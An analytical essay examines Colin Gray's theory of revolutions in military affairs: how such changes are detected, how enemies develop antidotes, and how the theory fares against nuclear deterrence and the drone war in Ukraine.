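Gray's own definition does not require success, so it should have avoided the problem. Observers could detect much of a radical change in peacetime from an army's training, doctrine and organisation, and would need a war only to find out whether the new methods worked. Near the end of the monograph, Gray warned that changing one's methods is easily confused with greatly improving one's performance, but he confused the two in his finding about the audit of war.

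Nuclear weapons show why the difference matters. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on a country that had none, and no two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war. The nuclear strategies of the Cold War were therefore never tested in war. Yet Gray wrote in 2001 that the nuclear revolution "was truly such". If he meant that, the bolder version of his claim cannot be right. The careful version still holds if it concerns how well a new way of fighting works, not whether one exists.

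### Noticing a change and understanding it

Thomas Mahnken's *Uncovering Ways of War* examines how well American intelligence detected new foreign ways of fighting between 1918 and 1941. Gray reports that the Americans were most likely to identify an innovation if it matched what they expected, if someone had demonstrated it in battle, or if their own armed services were interested in the same thing. They had trouble spotting or assessing unfamiliar methods, as well as familiar ones they disliked or thought unpromising.

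Mahnken's result for methods already demonstrated in battle supports Gray's emphasis on combat. But Mahnken also found that observers can recognise a new method in peacetime if they are already inclined to look for it. Observers' beliefs are therefore part of the difficulty, and a war will not necessarily correct them.

Gray thought that a country committed to one revolution was especially likely to misread another. He wrote that in the 1990s, while American defence professionals were busy debating what counted as an RMA, an extreme Islamic revival in the Middle East was adopting the tools of the information age and developing its own revolutionary way of fighting.

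Gray believed that noticing a change was usually easier than understanding its consequences. Governments tend to know roughly what forces a likely enemy has but misjudge what those forces will mean in a particular political and strategic setting. Precise information about weapons and movements does not prevent this mistake, because satellite images do not show what an enemy intends.

An army can understand a change and still fail to act on it. Gray credits the historian Antulio Echevarria with showing that the German army before 1914 understood modern weapons well and wrote excellent tactical doctrine for using them. When the war began, many commanders ignored the new drills, and their soldiers died as a result.

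Air power shows how long recognition can take. The Italian lieutenant Gavotti carried out the first aerial bombing in war on 1 November 1911, against the Turks in Libya. By then it was obvious that aircraft could attack people on the ground. Yet in 2006, after almost a century of further wars, Gray still described the quality of the air power revolution as controversial.

### Planning without proof

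Governments have to choose weapons and write doctrine long before they can know how the next war will go. Gray accepted this, writing that policy, strategy and force structure could not wait for scholars to finish their work, and that strategic advisers had to do their best with imperfect information. Drones present the same problem. Wirtz thought in 2025 that it was probably too early to judge their general effectiveness, but armies must already decide how many to buy.

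Gray expected social and cultural trends to give better early signs of a coming revolution than missile tests, defence contracts or manoeuvres, and possibly better than a limited demonstration in combat. The relevant trends are difficult to identify, because societies change in many ways at once and most of those changes never produce a new way of fighting.

Gray also relied on history. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a research organisation in London, argued in its *Strategic Survey* for 2004/05 that planners could not identify their most important problems by studying past RMAs. Gray replied that past experience is the only evidence anyone has, even if historians record it imperfectly.

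Gray relied particularly on Knox and Murray, who concluded from eight case studies that technology alone had rarely driven past revolutions. Successful innovators, they found, had worked on specific problems posed by an actual enemy, and had developed their doctrine in military cultures with a realistic sense of how chaotic war is. Planners can look for these features before a war starts. The American RMA of the 1990s lacked at least one of them, because the United States had no definite enemy after the Cold War. But Knox and Murray started from changes they already regarded as revolutions, so their list does not show how often the same features accompany reforms that achieve little.

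Gray suggested that the information revolution might be a military revolution, which would make proof in battle less important. If it was one, the American forces had to adopt computers whether or not anyone could prove their value in combat. To that extent, Gray wrote, transformation was "inevitable, unstoppable, and, in a sense, beyond criticism". People could also see the evidence for such an upheaval in the economy and daily life, without waiting for a war.

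This was a substantial concession, though it left the Pentagon free to choose which forces to build and which enemies to prepare for. Gray expected Americans to use information technology to increase their firepower, much as they had used earlier machines, and to benefit from it more in some kinds of war than in others. He never settled whether transformation was a response to a military revolution or merely an RMA, but he thought the answer made no difference to his main point, that military effectiveness has value only as a means to political ends.

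## How enemies answer a military revolution

Gray thought that no new way of fighting stays supreme, because the enemy has a will of its own. He drew this reason from the first page of *On War*, where Clausewitz compares war to a pair of wrestlers, each trying to throw the other and make him unable to resist. When one state gains an advantage, its rivals look for a tactical, operational, strategic, political or technological antidote. The innovator responds to the antidote, the rivals respond to that, and the exchange continues.

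In 2006 Gray claimed that revolutionary change always sets off a search for antidotes, and that "eventually, the antidotes triumph". The first claim follows fairly directly from the idea of a duel. No authority above states protects the loser, so rivals can't safely concede military superiority, and Gray called it a fantasy to think that the size of the American lead could discourage them for ever. The second claim needs evidence, because rivals may seek an antidote without finding one. Gray cited Knox and Murray, who concluded from their case studies that every RMA sooner or later provokes countermeasures.

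In the later Cold War, NATO relied on nuclear firepower to hold back larger Soviet armies. In the late 1970s Soviet planners revived their old idea of deep mechanised thrusts, which Gray considered an arguably effective answer. But the Americans were by then developing precision weapons and stealth aircraft, and Gray judged that these made the thrusts obsolescent at once. The two sides never fought, so their plans were never tested in war.

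### Kinds of antidote

The most obvious answer to a military revolution is to copy it. Gray expected rivals to catch up through their own discoveries, imitation, theft, purchase and espionage, especially after someone had demonstrated the new methods in war.

Emily Goldman and Andrew Ross, summing up a collection of studies that Gray admired, found that armies seldom copy another's method exactly, because the borrower's circumstances and values usually differ from the originator's. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, both built nuclear missiles but had quite different strategies for them for 40 years. Gray, who took part in the argument over this difference for 15 years or more, attributed it mainly to strategic and military culture, while many Americans attributed it to Soviet backwardness.

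A side with worse equipment can also compensate in other ways. Japanese military aircraft were clearly better than American ones early in 1942, but American pilots more than made up for this with new dogfighting tactics learned from painful experience. The Allies had inferior tanks in 1944–45 and relied on aircraft, artillery, infantry, greater numbers and shots at the sides and rear of German tanks. Gray thought that if the Allies had not already beaten the German air force, their errors in tank design might have been fatal to their armies.

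Some enemies refuse to fight the kind of war the innovator excels at. Gray thought intelligent opponents would attack the American style of warfare, not necessarily American soldiers. In Afghanistan in the 1980s, irregular fighters with some foreign weapons had already defeated a superpower, the Soviet Union.

Political pressure can work even when the innovator keeps winning battles. Gray expected enemies of the United States to try to cause American casualties for their political effect. If a new method fails to win quickly, the other side also has time to find allies, as happened in the wars against Napoleon and Germany.

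### The reservations of 1996

Gray had raised several of these points ten years earlier in *The Changing Nature of Warfare?*. That article begins with the American naval theorist Alfred Thayer Mahan's remark that tactics sometimes have to be torn down and rebuilt while the foundations of strategy remain. Three of the reservations about the RMA that Wirtz lists in his summary of Gray's article concern the enemy's response.

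Gray argued that success in war leads enemies to develop countermeasures. In war, as in sport, he wrote, what worked yesterday may not work tomorrow "precisely because it worked yesterday". Technology also spreads, and he expected the technology of the information-led RMA to spread especially fast because commercial companies had pioneered much of it and would sell it widely. He also argued that new capabilities bring new vulnerabilities. An army that depends on superior information suffers more when an enemy interrupts its data, so that data becomes an obvious target.

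Gray also found it odd that the Pentagon was preparing to make "a better job of waging Desert Storm", the 1991 war against Iraq, when many observers expected smaller and more political conflicts. He doubted that sensors and long-range weapons would be central to such wars. Wirtz thinks the attacks of 11 September 2001 supported Gray's view, and quotes a student's remark that precision strikes are ineffective when the target is the opponent's ideology.

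Wirtz also notes that the reservations were familiar lessons from military history. Planners could infer from them that enemies would find countermeasures, but not which ones. Nobody in the mid-1990s, Gray included, foresaw that the United States would use its new systems to hunt individual terrorists with remote-controlled aircraft.

### Mutual deterrence as an antidote

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for Gray's theory, since no defence can reliably stop a large nuclear attack. Gray argued that rivals had answered the weapons by copying them. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima, and in time each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering an attack. The weapons were still just as destructive, but neither government could expect to gain by using them against the other. Gray concluded that mutual deterrence had "all but neutralized"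 the nuclear revolution politically and strategically, though not militarily.

Calling mutual deterrence a "triumph" stretches the word's meaning. Deterrence works only while fear restrains both governments, and Gray himself called it a dangerous fallacy to think that anyone can make it reliable. If it failed, nobody would be protected.

Gray held that mutual deterrence had neutralised the nuclear revolution only during the Cold War. By 2006 a "trickle" of new regional states had acquired nuclear weapons, and he no longer believed that the revolution was neutralised. A new nuclear state may have neighbours without nuclear weapons, and its bombs keep much of their original value against those neighbours. The same bombs might also deter a far stronger conventional power such as the United States. In that case, the spread of nuclear weapons would be an antidote to the information-led RMA.

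### An adaptable force and Alexander's army

Gray recommended an RMA that was "adaptable, flexible, and dynamic", so that the innovator could change its methods when the enemy found an answer. He gave examples from air power of what happens without this flexibility. Germany built an air force with too short a range, and he thought the force's defects may well have lost Germany the war. The United States prepared so single-mindedly for nuclear war in the 1950s and 1960s that it entered Vietnam desperately short of aircraft to support ground troops. It also found that its fighters needed guns for old-fashioned dogfights.

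Gray's model was the army of Alexander the Great. Alexander inherited a combined-arms force from his father, Philip II of Macedon, and improved it. Between 334 and 323 BC he led it against regular and irregular Greek, Persian and Indian forces, in every kind of weather and over some of the world's worst terrain. He fought limited wars as well as wars of conquest, and used diplomacy when it would save his soldiers' lives. Gray, who relied on a study by David Lonsdale, stressed that no enemy defeated Alexander in battle.

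Alexander's record is hard to reconcile with a theory in which the antidotes eventually triumph. His enemies had more than a decade and a vast territory in which to find an answer. Gray himself says that some devised cunning ways to offset Greek strengths, but they still lost.

Gray attributed Alexander's success mainly to his genius and his soldiers' loyalty, and only secondarily to his RMA. On this account, Alexander's enemies failed to find an antidote to him rather than to his methods, so their failure doesn't contradict the theory that enemies find antidotes to an RMA. But it also makes his army a weaker argument for adaptable forces, since other armies don't have a commander like him.

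Alexander faced his worst difficulties after he had defeated the Persian empire. Gray compared them to those of the Americans in Iraq after 2003, where the old regime fell quickly and its collapse gave local warlords an opportunity to resist. Such resistance might count as a political antidote to a military revolution, though in Alexander's case it came too late to save the empire.

The advice to be adaptable is also hard to follow. Gray accepted that few armed forces, if any, are equally good at every kind of war. A government with a limited budget must decide which wars to prepare for less thoroughly, and the advice doesn't settle that choice.

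### How long "eventually" can be

Gray claimed that antidotes to a military revolution triumph, but he set no time limit. If a critic names a revolution that nobody has answered, a supporter can always reply that the answer is still to come. This makes the claim very hard to refute and not much use to a country under attack. Japan surrendered within days of the second atomic bomb, and the Soviet test four years later came too late to help it.

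Other writers on RMAs put more weight on the early advantage. Krepinevich observed in 1994 that military organisations which failed to adapt had declined, "often quite quickly". Hundley, in the RAND study, wrote that the first nation to use an RMA in combat frequently gains an enormous and immediate advantage. Gray agreed but replied that the nation that wins the final combat wins the war, whatever happened at the start.

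Gray recognised that not every country survives long enough to adapt. He wrote that an enemy may defeat an unfamiliar style of war by copying some of it and evading the rest, provided it has "the space, which is to say the time" to do so. The Soviet Union had that space in 1941, but France did not in May 1940. Krepinevich pointed out that the French army had already wasted the warning it received from Germany's campaign in Poland.

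This condition makes the theory narrower and more believable. Other states will probably find an answer to a new way of fighting, but its first victims may not survive long enough to use it. The theory would be more useful if it also estimated how long the answers take, which varies widely. The Soviet Union needed four years to test its own atomic bomb, while in Ukraine, according to Army Technology, improved countermeasures can make even an elite type of drone redundant within a few weeks.

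### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has lasted long enough for both sides to answer each other many times. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, followed this process through 2024 in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*. According to the report's introduction, a long war forces both sides to keep adapting and counter-adapting if neither wins in the opening phases, a condition much like Gray's.

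Some observers think drones have fundamentally changed warfare. Wirtz cites Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, who believes an age of "precise mass" has begun, in which armies will fight largely with huge numbers of accurate uncrewed systems. He also cites Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who wrote in 2024 that drones had accounted for two-thirds of the Russian tanks destroyed in the war. They also wrote that artificial intelligence, used in drones and to search for targets, is rapidly changing the character of war.

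Wirtz is more cautious. He regards drones as the next phase of the information-led RMA, but he can imagine a well-coordinated force with better sensors, jamming and drone-killing drones breaking through before enemy drones have much effect. He expects some future technology to make drones less important in turn.

Wirtz also thinks two drone operations in 2025 succeeded more because of the ingenuity and daring of the people involved than because of the drones. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and destroyed long-range bombers, and Israeli special forces launched drones from inside Iran against its air defences.

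### What the cost of a drone shows

Milley and Schmidt's strongest argument is about cost. A first-person-view (FPV) drone, which an operator steers by watching video from its camera, can cost just $500, and they say ten of them can immobilise a $10 million Russian tank. At that price, the tank costs 2,000 times as much as the ten drones.

Suppose that countermeasures made each drone only a tenth as effective, raising the number needed from ten to 100. The drones would then cost $50,000, and the ratio would still be 200 to 1. Even countermeasures this successful could therefore leave the attacker with most of the financial advantage.

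Countermeasures can also make each drone more expensive. Russia has invested heavily in drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which makes them immune to jamming. But the Kyiv Independent reported in 2026 that the price of a 50-kilometre spool had risen from about $300 to about $2,500, while an ordinary radio-controlled drone could cost as little as $350. A basic drone with its cable would then cost roughly $2,850, and 100 of them would cost $285,000, which lowers the hypothetical ratio to about 35 to 1. Both armies import most of their cable from China, so using these drones to avoid jamming has created a new dependence, much as Gray expected in 1996.

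Measured hit rates for drones are scarce. Fibre-optic drones reportedly miss as much as 80 per cent of the time, according to Army Technology. For drones in general, Ukrainian totals suggest a rough estimate of one confirmed strike for every three drones used. Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, or at least 2.4 million over the year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Its defence ministry counted 819,737 video-confirmed drone strikes in the same year, according to DroneXL (2026). The two totals may not cover the same types of drone, however, and some drones fly more than once.

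The ministry also credited drones with more than 80 per cent of confirmed targets destroyed. About 29,000 of its strikes were on heavy armour, but this is not the number of vehicles destroyed, since a tank may take several hits.

The cost ratio covers only the drones and the tank, and excludes the operators and their training, the reconnaissance needed to find the tank, and drones lost without finding a target. At $500 each, 200,000 drones a month cost $100 million. The ratio also treats an immobilised tank as a total loss, although its own side may recover and repair it. The ratio is proportionally smaller if the tank is an older model worth less than $10 million.

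The ratio also doesn't show whether drones can do an army's other work. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that dust, ice, fog, cold, jamming and interception all interfere with the most common FPV drones. Units using them on crowded radio frequencies also have trouble coordinating and may hit their own side. RUSI's researchers, whom Wirtz cites, found that drones work better alongside artillery, which disrupts jammers, damages air defences and forces infantry to take cover. This fits Gray's view in 1996 that new systems would often make older weapons more effective rather than replace them.

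The low price also makes the weapon easy to copy, so Russia can make the same calculation about Ukrainian vehicles. In August 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research organisation, described Russian drone attacks on a supply road near Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine. A Ukrainian serviceman reported that the Russians hit two or three vehicles there every day and that troops had to bring up supplies on foot. Drones may still be revolutionary if both armies have them, but neither army can then count on them for a lasting lead.

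Ukraine's problems with its drones are a reason for other countries not to depend on drones too heavily. Justin Bronk of RUSI cited those problems when he gave Western forces this warning, according to Forces News' *Stop the over-reliance on drones to win future battles*.

### Long-range drones and air defence

Ukraine's long-range attacks on Russia provide the clearest evidence of a partial antidote. When Ukraine sends 100 to 150 drones at a well-defended target, about ten arrive on average, according to a RUSI study reported in dev.ua's *russian air defense misses approximately 10% of strike drones*. Each drone costs between $20,000 and $80,000, so Ukraine spends roughly $200,000 to $1.2 million for each one that gets through.

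But Russia is too large to defend everywhere. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports the same study's finding that Ukraine has become better at hitting sites without air defences. Ukraine often chooses sites with flammable or sensitive materials, where a few drones can cause damage that spreads.

A Ukrainian officer estimated that only 20 to 30 per cent of long-range drones overall get through Russian defences, according to Defence Blog's *Cheap drones are beating Russia's billion-dollar air defenses*. Yet by spring 2026 the attacks had forced nearly all the major refineries in central Russia to halt or cut production, which removed about a quarter of the country's refining capacity. *Precise Mass in Action*, a *RUSI Journal* study of the same campaign, concluded that current drones can have a strategic impact on the defender.

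Ukraine's defences have become less effective against Russian long-range drones. They intercepted 98 per cent in February 2025 but as few as 80 per cent in October, according to Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site. The share getting through therefore rose as much as tenfold, from 2 to 20 per cent. Ukraine also attacked the factories and suppliers that produce the drones, and from August the number that Russia launched declined steadily.
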